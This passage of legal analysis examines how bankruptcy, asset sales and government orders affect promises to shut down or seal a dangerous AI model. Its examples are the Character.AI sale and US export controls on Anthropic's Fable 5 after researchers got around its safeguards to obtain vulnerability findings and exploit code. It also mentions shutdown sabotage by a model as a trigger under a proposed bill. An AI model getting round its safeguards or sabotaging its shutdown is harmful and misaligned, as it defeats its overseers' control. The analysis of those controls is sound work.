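If C goes bankrupt, A could gain a way to stop C's copy. Under section 365(c)(1), a bankrupt company cannot assume or assign a contract without the other side's consent if the law outside bankruptcy excuses that side from dealing with anyone else. Non-exclusive patent and copyright licences fall under this rule because patent and copyright owners may choose whom to license.

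Courts disagree about whether the rule applies when the bankrupt company only wants to keep the licence for itself. Morgan Lewis describes three approaches:

- **The hypothetical test.** A company cannot keep a licence that the law would not let it transfer, even if it has no plan to transfer it. The Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits follow this test, which sticks closely to the words "assume or assign".
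- **The actual test.** A company can keep the licence unless it really intends to transfer it. The First and Fifth Circuits prefer this test. In *Institut Pasteur v. Cambridge Biotech* (1997), the First Circuit looked at who would actually perform the contract after the filing.
- **The *Footstar* test.** A bankruptcy court in New York lets a company's own management keep a licence but does not let an independent trustee do so.

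If C files in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, A may be able to end C's use by refusing consent. If C files in Houston, which is in the Fifth Circuit, C can probably keep the licence. Large companies can often file in more than one place, so C's lawyers would consider this before choosing a court.

The result is less certain if the weights are protected only as a trade secret. A would have to show that state law, and not just its contract, bars the transfer of C's licence. If A failed, C's trustee might be able to assign the licence to a company A would not have trusted with them. That company would have to give adequate assurance that it would perform the contract, including any security terms, and A could challenge that assurance in court.

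C's promise to seal its copy when A gives a safety warning should hold up fairly well in C's bankruptcy. If C keeps the licence, it must also accept the promise. If C rejects the licence, A can treat the breach as ending C's permission to use the weights. Either way, A should get the bankruptcy court's permission before it acts. In *Computer Communications v. Codex* (1987), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the automatic stay by terminating a contract with a bankrupt supplier without the court's permission.

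### B's promise to seal its copy

B is harder to stop because it owns part of the weights and does not need A's licence. Suppose both labs have promised in writing to seal their copies within two days of a warning that the model is severely dangerous. B goes bankrupt while the model is earning most of B's revenue, and A sends the warning.

B's creditors would want B to reject the agreement, and B probably can. A might object that the agreement is not executory, because B owed nothing until A sent a warning. But in *Lubrizol* the court counted duties to refrain from doing something, and duties that arise only if some event happens, as unfinished performance. The later cases did not reverse that part of the decision, and both labs still owed each other such duties.

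The judge would mainly ask whether rejection makes business sense for the estate. A large damages claim can weigh against rejection because it leaves less for the other creditors. When the battery maker Exide wanted to reject a trademark licence, the licensee claimed it would lose $67 million. The bankruptcy judge thought the real figure was much lower, noted that creditors had already filed about $900 million of unsecured claims, and approved the rejection in 2006. An appeals court later decided that Exide could not reject the contract because it was not executory.

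A would struggle to prove a large claim, because damages compensate A only for its own losses and a dangerous model might mostly hurt other people. If A proved losses of $10 million and B's unsecured creditors received five cents on the dollar, A would get $500,000 and B would keep running the model. The contract could set a higher sum in advance, but courts refuse to enforce a sum that is really a penalty.

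A has more leverage if the agreement also contains promises that B's creditors value, such as A's promise to share revenue. If B rejected its promise to seal, it would lose those too, and A could treat its own obligations as over. If B kept the agreement, it would have to honour the promise to seal, and a later breach would give A a claim that ranks ahead of B's old debts. A should put both promises in one contract and make each depend on the other, because judges sometimes treat unrelated promises in one document as separate contracts.

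If A went bankrupt instead, its trustee could reject A's promise to B in the same way. B would keep its 40% share and its copy, since A's breach does not undo B's ownership. But if B had a contractual veto over whom A licenses, rejection might reduce that veto to a claim for money.

### Whether an injunction would survive

If the contract is rejected in bankruptcy, A will find it much harder to get an order that B stop running the model. Easterbrook wrote in *Sunbeam* that a company that rejects a contract no longer has to perform it and owes damages instead. Section 365(n) supports this, because it denies licensees any right to make the owner perform, except the right to enforce the exclusivity of a licence.

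A's best argument starts from the Code's definition of a "claim", which includes a right to a court order only if the breach also gives rise to a right to payment. In *Udell* (1994), an employee of a carpet company promised not to compete with it after leaving, and later filed for bankruptcy. The Seventh Circuit held that the employer's right to an injunction was not a claim, because the money due under the contract was not a substitute for the injunction. A could likewise argue that no payment can make up for leaving a dangerous model running.

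B's creditors would answer that *Udell* was not about rejection, and that an injunction would force B to keep a promise it had rejected. They could also cite *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), in which the Supreme Court treated an order to clean up a waste site as a debt because by then the state wanted only money from the owner. That case helps them less, since A wants the model shut down, not money. A closer comparison is a franchisee that rejects its franchise agreement, and bankruptcy courts have disagreed about whether it must still keep its promise not to compete.

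No court appears to have decided whether a promise to shut down a model can still be enforced by injunction after the contract is rejected. A's argument is reasonable, but the creditors' is probably stronger if B owns the weights outright and only the rejected contract obliges it to shut the model down. Even if A had won an injunction before B filed for bankruptcy, the automatic stay would probably require A to ask the bankruptcy court before enforcing it.

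### Keeping ownership instead of relying on a promise

A shutdown right is more secure if B never owned an unrestricted right to run the model. In *Tempnology*, the Supreme Court relied on the rule that an estate cannot have more than the debtor had. Suppose A owned all the weights and licensed B to run them only while no safety warning was in force. B's estate would receive only that limited right. Even if B's trustee rejected the licence, B would not gain permission to run the model after a warning.

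The wording matters because "B may run the model only while no warning is in force" limits B's right, whereas "B promises to stop after a warning" creates a duty that B might reject. The warning must concern safety, not B's finances, or section 365(e) could make the limit unenforceable. Even with the right wording, if B had paid the full value of the weights and bore all the risk, its creditors could argue that B really owned them and that the limit was only a promise, and a judge might agree.

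A developer that already owns a model could create a similar limit by transferring the weights to an independent body and taking back a licence that ends after a safety warning. If the developer later went bankrupt, its trustee could not recover full ownership by rejecting the licence. But the trustee could challenge the transfer if the developer had made it while insolvent, received little in return, and filed for bankruptcy within two years. State law often allows a challenge for longer. The developer should therefore make the transfer while it can still pay its debts, and get real value for it.

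## What a buyer of the weights takes on, and the sale of Character.AI

Lab A might sell its stake before anyone shuts the model down. Suppose company D wants to buy A's 60% share, A's copy of the weights and the business that runs the model. A has published a safety policy of withdrawing any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. It has also signed a contract with B to withdraw this model by the end of 2027. Whether D has to respect either commitment depends mostly on how it makes the purchase.

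### Merging with the seller

D can acquire the whole of A through a merger. Under section 259 of Delaware's corporation law, the surviving company takes on the "debts, liabilities and duties" of both, so B can enforce the 2027 promise against that company as it could have against A.

Buyers often merge the target with a new subsidiary instead, so that the target survives under new ownership. A would then still be a party to its contract with B. In *Meso Scale v. Roche* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a merger of this kind did not transfer the acquired company's contracts to anyone. D can therefore keep A's useful licences without asking for consent, but A is still bound by its promises. D would control A, though, and might decide to break the promise and pay damages. B could protect itself with a clause that requires an earlier withdrawal if A's ownership changes.

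The safety policy also stays in force after a merger, but only until D changes it. A policy is not normally a contract, and A could have rewritten it at any time. If A is one of the largest developers, California's SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, but does not prevent the change. D would take a bigger risk by leaving the old policy on A's website and not following it, because regulators could treat that as deceiving customers.

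### Buying only the assets

D can also buy the share, the file and any other assets it wants without buying the rest of A. American courts generally hold D only to the contracts and debts it accepts in the purchase agreement. They make exceptions if D implicitly agreed to take on an obligation, if the deal was effectively a merger, if D is essentially A under a new name, or if the parties arranged the sale to cheat A's creditors. If no exception applies, B cannot enforce a promise against D that D did not accept in the agreement.

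California adds an exception for injuries. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder after its maker had sold the business and dissolved. The state's Supreme Court let him sue the buyer, which was still making the same line of ladders. Someone the model injured before the sale might use this ruling against D. The ruling would not help B, because it covers compensation for injuries and does not enforce the seller's promises.

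B can still sue A for breach if A sells to a company that will not withdraw the model. If B hears about the deal in time, it can ask a court to block the sale. B might also sue D for interfering with the contract, but would have to show that D knew of the promise and deliberately caused the breach.

### Buying free and clear from a bankrupt seller

If A is bankrupt, D can ask the court for a free-and-clear sale. Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the estate sell property free of someone else's interest in it if at least one of these conditions holds:

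- other law permits such a sale;
- the holder of the interest consents;
- the interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all the liens on the property;
- there is a genuine dispute about the interest;
- a court could make the holder accept money instead.

Courts have read an "interest" in property broadly, to cover more than mortgages and shares. The Third Circuit let American Airlines take the assets of the bankrupt airline TWA free of employees' discrimination claims and of travel vouchers that TWA had promised flight attendants in a settlement (*In re Trans World Airlines*, 2003). Bankruptcy courts in Delaware, where many large companies file, must follow that ruling.

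B would argue that the last condition fails for its 2027 promise, because money cannot replace the withdrawal of a dangerous model. D would answer that B never had an interest in A's share, only a contract that A's estate can reject. D would probably win, leaving B with only a claim for damages. B could also lose by staying silent, because in *FutureSource v. Reuters* (2002) the Seventh Circuit treated a company's failure to object after notice as consent to the sale.

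A sale order does not protect the buyer from every claim, however. General Motors sold its business free and clear in 2009, and a dangerous defect in its ignition switches became public years later. The Second Circuit held in 2016 that the order did not protect the new company from claims by drivers whom the old company should have notified of the sale but didn't. An order also does not excuse what a buyer does after the sale. If D runs the model and it helps someone build a weapon, the victims can sue D for its own negligence. D must also obey the same safety laws as any other developer.

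The sale might also end a licensee's rights. In *Qualitech* (2003), the Seventh Circuit held that a free-and-clear sale had ended the lease of a tenant who had not objected, even though another section of the Code protects tenants when a landlord rejects a lease. A New Jersey bankruptcy court reached the opposite result for trademark licensees in *Crumbs Bake Shop* (2014), because they had not consented to losing their rights. C should therefore object in writing to any order that might end its licence.

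Objectors must also act quickly, because under section 363(m) an appeal usually cannot undo a completed sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court paused the sale first.

| A's commitment or another party's right | Merger | Asset purchase | Free-and-clear sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's published safety policy | Continues until D changes it | Does not bind D | Does not bind D |
| A's promise to B to withdraw the model | Still enforceable | Binds D only if D accepts it, with rare exceptions | Probably becomes a claim for money |
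| C's licence | Continues | Usually continues, though less certain for trade secrets | Probably continues if C objects in time |
| B's 40% share and its copy | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected, unless the court lets the trustee sell the whole model |

### Attaching a restriction to the weights

B would prefer a restriction that binds anyone who buys the weights. English law has allowed such restrictions on land since *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848). The buyer of a garden in London's Leicester Square wanted to build on it, although an earlier owner had promised to keep it open. The court stopped him because he knew about the promise when he bought the land.

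Courts are much less willing to let restrictions follow other kinds of property. Lexmark sold some printer cartridges at a discount on condition that customers used them only once. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents to enforce that condition against a company that refilled the cartridges. The Court left open a contract claim by Lexmark against the original customers, so Lexmark's position was much like B's after an asset sale.

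Ships are a partial exception in English law. In the *Strathcona* case (1926), the Privy Council, the highest court for much of the British Empire, stopped the buyer of a ship from using it in breach of a charter the buyer had known about. In 1958 an English judge refused to follow that decision, so B could not rely on it with much confidence.

Trade secret law may suit B better. Under the federal statute, someone can misappropriate a secret by using it without consent when they know, or have reason to know, that it came through a person who owed the claimant a duty to limit its use. If A had promised B not to run the model after 2027, D would be getting the weights through such a person. D could reply that A was selling its own secret, and the law is unsettled on that point for co-owners. Because the claim depends on what D knew or had reason to know, B should at least send D a copy of the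 promise before the sale.

B could also ask A for a security interest in A's 60% share, since such an interest can secure a promise to withdraw a model as well as a debt. The interest would generally survive an ordinary sale, so B could take and sell the share if D kept the model running. In a free-and-clear sale, the interest would normally attach to the sale money instead, so B would receive cash and D would get the model without the restriction.

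Another option is a chain of contracts, in which D promises to withdraw the model and to demand the same promise from any later buyer. If one owner fails to pass the promise on, later buyers are not bound by it. Keeping ownership and granting only a limited licence is safer, as it also is when a co-owner goes bankrupt.

### The sale of Character.AI

In late 2026, a bankruptcy court in Delaware was considering a free-and-clear sale that included the AI models of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In 2024 Google hired the founders back and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's models. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) puts the fee at $2.7 billion.

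The company then faced lawsuits and investigations over harm to children. A mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide sued it in 2024, and the case settled in October 2026, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). In 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed under Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million of debt, which it blamed on high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the company's losses at $8–9 million a month. The company warned that the platform would shut down completely if no buyer came forward, according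 to Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026).

The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice of its proposal to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets, free and clear "to the fullest extent authorized by section 363". Disney made the opening bid for part of them, offering $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of its intellectual property.

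Disney and Character.AI signed a services agreement on 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, summarises a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire technology without the legal problems. If the report is right, Disney wanted the protection of a free-and-clear sale, which an ordinary purchase might not offer.

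Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, owned by the investment fund Octave Fund I, became the opening bidder for the rest of the business. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the LLC was a day old when Character.AI chose it on 14 November. It first offered $10 million in cash. At the auction on 1 December, it raised the cash offer to $24.7 million, about three months of Character.AI's losses. Other consideration brought the bid to more than $32 million. The backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration.

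Smirks and Pangs would get the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court moved the sale hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December. In early December the judge had not yet approved either deal, and the company expected to complete both around the end of the month.

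### What the buyer agreed to

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November. In it, Character.AI made promises about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but those promises end when the sale closes. The buyer did not commit to following any privacy or safety rules afterwards.

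The contract also requires a court order that approves the transfer of users' chats without anyone's further consent and finds the buyer not liable for "any user interactions" that took place before closing. The order must not impose obligations the buyer has not accepted. The judge can refuse to approve a sale on those terms, but if he adds conditions the buyer dislikes, the buyer may be able to withdraw. The backup bidder could then take its place, or the platform could shut down.

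These were the terms when the price was $10 million, and the parties may have changed them since. The announcement of the auction result describes Smirks and Pangs as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI, but users would find this public statement hard to enforce.

### What the attorneys general asked for

State attorneys general intervened two days after the filing. In their notice of 14 October, they said any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

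Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract Character.AI offered bidders in November contained none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. The contract transferred the assets "as is". Judge Brendan Shannon had indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules, and approved the rules on 4 November.

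By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The chats for sale came from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) objects that the buyer would not have to delete people's data on request.

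Jones reports that the states also asked the judge, in a filing of 20 November, to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that a consumer group had written to the judge a week earlier, saying there was precedent for "algorithmic disgorgement", meaning the deletion of such models, but had not asked for any particular order.

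Excluding a model from a sale does not delete it. The model would stay with an estate that could hardly afford to run it, so exclusion would probably take it out of service, at least for a while. The estate would still have to store the weights, find another buyer or ask to abandon them.

The company made one large concession, announcing that no under-18 accounts, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. Withholding that data does not remove what the models learned from minors' chats. Jones cites the company's disclosure that it trains on users' interactions, and argues that deleting the chats would not prove that the models no longer contained them. According to the states' filings, the company had told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from. The judge could use those records to identify which models the states' request would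 cover.

### Who could still run the models

Character.AI trained its early models from scratch and later described them publicly as a family called Kaiju. In October 2024, after the Google deal, its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become extremely expensive. The company then moved to adapting open-weight models from other developers. The News International calls the models in the sale "proprietary", but a company can also use that word for models it has adapted. The company's announcement mentions only "AI models", so it is unclear how many of each kind Smirks and Pangs would get.

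A buyer can acquire the secret weights of Character.AI's own models, subject to any licences. For a model adapted from another developer's, the buyer acquires only what Character.AI added and still needs a licence from the original developer, which is usually free to anyone who accepts the terms. The buyer could delete its adapted version, but others could still adapt the original.

| Party | Its position if the sale closes | Could it run a model after Smirks and Pangs deleted its copies? |
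|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs | Owns the platform and the models that Character.AI sold | No |
| Google | Non-exclusive licence since 2024 | Yes, for the models in its licence, if it kept copies |
| Disney | Non-exclusive, perpetual licence | Only if it has weights to run |
| Anyone else | Access to published base models | Yes, but without Character.AI's changes |

Google's licence should survive the sale, because the estate can sell only what it owns and Google could object to losing its rights. The licence terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Smirks and Pangs could, on safety grounds, make Google stop using an older model. Faisal reports that Disney's licence covers code for training and safety but not user data or finished models. If so, Disney could use the methods in its own products but could not keep Character.AI's existing chatbots running.

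Smirks and Pangs could therefore close the platform and erase its own files, but it could not end other parties' use of the technology. Someone worried about a particular model would need to know who had received its weights before the bankruptcy.

### How privacy promises shaped the 23andMe sale

The states had more influence over users' data than over the models' safety, partly because of a rule Congress added to the Bankruptcy Code in 2005. A few years earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had sued Toysmart, a failed online shop, for trying to sell its customer list after promising never to share it.

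If a company files for bankruptcy while its privacy policy prohibits transferring personal information to outsiders, Section 363(b)(1) now allows the estate to sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after a hearing. Before the hearing, a consumer privacy ombudsman must be appointed to advise the judge. The judge must consider the circumstances of the sale and find no showing that it would break other laws. Lucy Thomson was appointed ombudsman in Character.AI's case on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

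These promises mattered when the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding the genetic data of about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy allowed the company to transfer their data in bankruptcy, but the policy would continue to apply to that data. More than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' express consent, and the court had an ombudsman examine the planned sale.

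TTAM, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won the auction with a $305 million bid. It promised to follow the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. It also promised not to pass genetic data to a later buyer unless that buyer accepted the same policies. B would want this kind of chain of contracts for the weights. The judge approved the sale in June 2025, although several states still objected.

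### Why safety promises get less protection

No comparable rule protects a promise about a model's safety. If A had told the public that it would withdraw a dangerous model, section 363(b)(1) would not require the judge to consider that promise, and no ombudsman would test the model before the sale. The section covers identifying information that individuals gave the company as consumers. B could try to argue that a model that had memorised customers' details contained such information, but that would protect the customers, not the people someone might attack with the model's help.

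Outside bankruptcy, privacy promises are also easier to enforce than safety policies. A company makes them to particular customers about their own data, and breaking them can violate consumer-protection or genetic-privacy laws. A safety policy usually isn't a promise to any particular person, and developers commonly reserve the right to revise it. A judge who wanted to hold D to A's policy would first have to decide who had the right to enforce it.

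The Code gives some protection if the seller is a nonprofit. Under section 363(d), a bankrupt charity can sell property only if the sale complies with the other laws that govern transfers by charities. A state attorney general could argue that selling weights to a company that ignored the charity's safety purpose would break those laws. The rule would not cover a for-profit company merely because a nonprofit controlled it.

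A bankrupt seller can still favour a buyer that accepts its safety promises. Character.AI's bidding rules referred to "higher or otherwise better offers", a common phrase that lets the seller consider more than the price. The 23andMe auction did not really test this, because TTAM also offered the most money.

Suppose D offers $60 million for A's share without the 2027 promise, and another bidder offers $55 million and agrees to withdraw the model on time. A's creditors would object to losing $5 million. But the lower bid would remove B's claim for damages, which might reduce what the other creditors received, and would give B less reason to fight the sale. If B's claim were large enough, A's managers could defend the lower bid on financial grounds alone.

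## When courts and governments order a shutdown or demand a model

Owners, lenders and buyers can weaken a private promise to shut a model down, but they cannot use a contract to avoid a lawful government order. Officials and judges can stop a model even if every owner wants to run it, and they may also be able to demand a model from an unwilling developer.

A government can sometimes order an owner to destroy property without paying for it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia official's order that a landowner cut down cedar trees carrying a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, although the state paid nothing for the value of the trees. Virginia had passed a statute about that disease, but no federal statute appears to give officials a general power to order the deletion of a dangerous model, so they have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

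| Power | Legal basis | Who must obey | Can it require deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The company that receives the government's letter | No, it restricts transfers and perhaps access |
| EU power over general-purpose models | Article 93 of the AI Act | The provider that puts the model on the EU market | Not expressly |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders | Consumer-protection and children's privacy law | The company that broke the law | Yes |
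| Destruction of infringing copies | 17 U.S.C. § 503 | The losing side in a copyright case | Yes, if the judge chooses |
| Compelled supply | Defense Production Act | The company that receives the order | No, it requires the company to supply something |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

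At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. The letter also covered sending the models abroad, moving them between foreign countries, and transferring them within a foreign country, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

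Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

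Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaw narrow and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of it. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the flaw could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

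Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 30 June, Commerce told the company by letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

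The order restricted access but did not require Anthropic to delete anything. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could restore Fable 5 the day after Commerce lifted the controls.

Customers' contracts did not protect them while the order lasted. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. Its complaint claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Licensee C would be in Legion's position if it used the model through A's servers.

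### Whether Commerce had the power

Commerce relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act lets it set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce can impose this requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without consulting the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

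Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible. Export law covers "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model's answer explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer may count as technology, and a company that sends it to a foreigner may be exporting it. The government could also argue that a foreign lab might gain much of what Fable 5 can do through distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers.

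The main objection is that using a model is not an export, because the user receives only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using a model to cloud computing, which Commerce has treated as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

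Distillation does not fully answer this objection. The Harvard essay points out that giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The order's breadth is another weakness, because a rule about military intelligence in China and Russia is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian employee of a legal-technology company.

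For ordinary users, the objections are stronger than the government's case, but they do not apply to the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case for barring B from sending its copy abroad than it had for barring foreigners from sending prompts to Fable 5.

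The government can also limit a model's release without a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers after the government asked it to. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies outside this process now know the department has "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026). He also testified that no other department had needed to approve the letter to Anthropic.

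### Powers written for AI models

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and can make any safety commitments the provider offers legally binding. Although this is formally a "request", a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

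The Commission could not use this power until 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have publicly restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model since.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same meanings presumably apply to models. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching more users, and recalling it means getting it back from the people who already have it or disabling it for them. If C had its own copy in Europe, the Commission would need to order a recall, and A would need a contract that let it make C comply. Neither definition mentions destroying the provider's own copy. Article 93 concerns models on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that a lab keeps entirely for internal use.

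The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further in some respects. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large provider to shut down a model after a "covered incident". The provider could ask the Secretary to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, and could also go to court. Ignoring the order could cost up to $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

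The bill would not give A what it wants. A covered incident is one that has already happened outside testing, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. If A's engineers discovered that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, that would probably not qualify. A company that received an order would also have to preserve the weights, so A could not delete its copy. The bill covers only companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not apply to B if B kept its copy in storage.

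### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has made several companies delete models, mainly because of how they obtained or used the data. The photo-storage company Everalbum had trained facial-recognition models on its users' pictures and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. In 2021 it agreed to delete the models as well as the data. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy algorithms built with information that its Kurbo diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

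The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff wrongly accused customers because of false matches. A 2023 settlement required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models developed from them, and barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. In 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to delete browsing data it had passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, along with the algorithms derived from that data.

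All four companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether to impose deletion on a developer that contested it. The models were also worth far less than a frontier model. A lab facing such an order would argue that destroying a model worth billions of dollars is disproportionate if only a small part of its training data was unlawful.

Rite Aid is the closest precedent for a dangerous model, because the FTC objected to the system's harm to customers as well as the company's handling of data. The FTC can act against a business practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It could try to apply that test to a lab that sold access to a model it knew to be dangerous. If it succeeded, A would have to withdraw the model, but the FTC would need a further reason to demand deletion instead of secure storage.

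European privacy regulators may be able to order a model's deletion, even though Article 93 does not mention deletion. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates those regulators, advised that they could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data if erasure was proportionate.

Copyright law gives American judges a similar power. Under 17 U.S.C. § 503, a court can impound allegedly infringing copies during a lawsuit and order their destruction in its final judgment. The section also covers "articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced", a phrase written for things like printing plates and film negatives. A publisher could therefore ask a court to order a model destroyed if it readily reproduces the publisher's work, even if the court did not consider the weights a copy.

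In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. No American court appears to have ordered the destruction of a large language model for copyright infringement. Copyright law permits judges to order destruction but doesn't require it, and they can choose a less drastic remedy, such as damages or filters that block the copied text. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, it also agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not its models.

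Courts can also forbid deletion. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for destroying any. In the Times case, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep records of ChatGPT's answers that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted several months. If A's model had already hurt someone, A would need to keep the weights until the case ended or the judge allowed their deletion. A could still seal them, as long as the court's experts could examine them.

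### Who must obey when several people hold copies

Commerce wrote only to Anthropic, but access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds ended too, because Anthropic decided who could use the model. If A received the same letter, B could keep serving the model from its own copy until it also received one.

American court orders have a similar limit. Under the federal rules of procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their staff and agents, and anyone with notice of the order who actively helps them break it. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), the appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". B could therefore keep a copy it already owned without breaking an order against A, but it would break the order if it hid A's copy for A.

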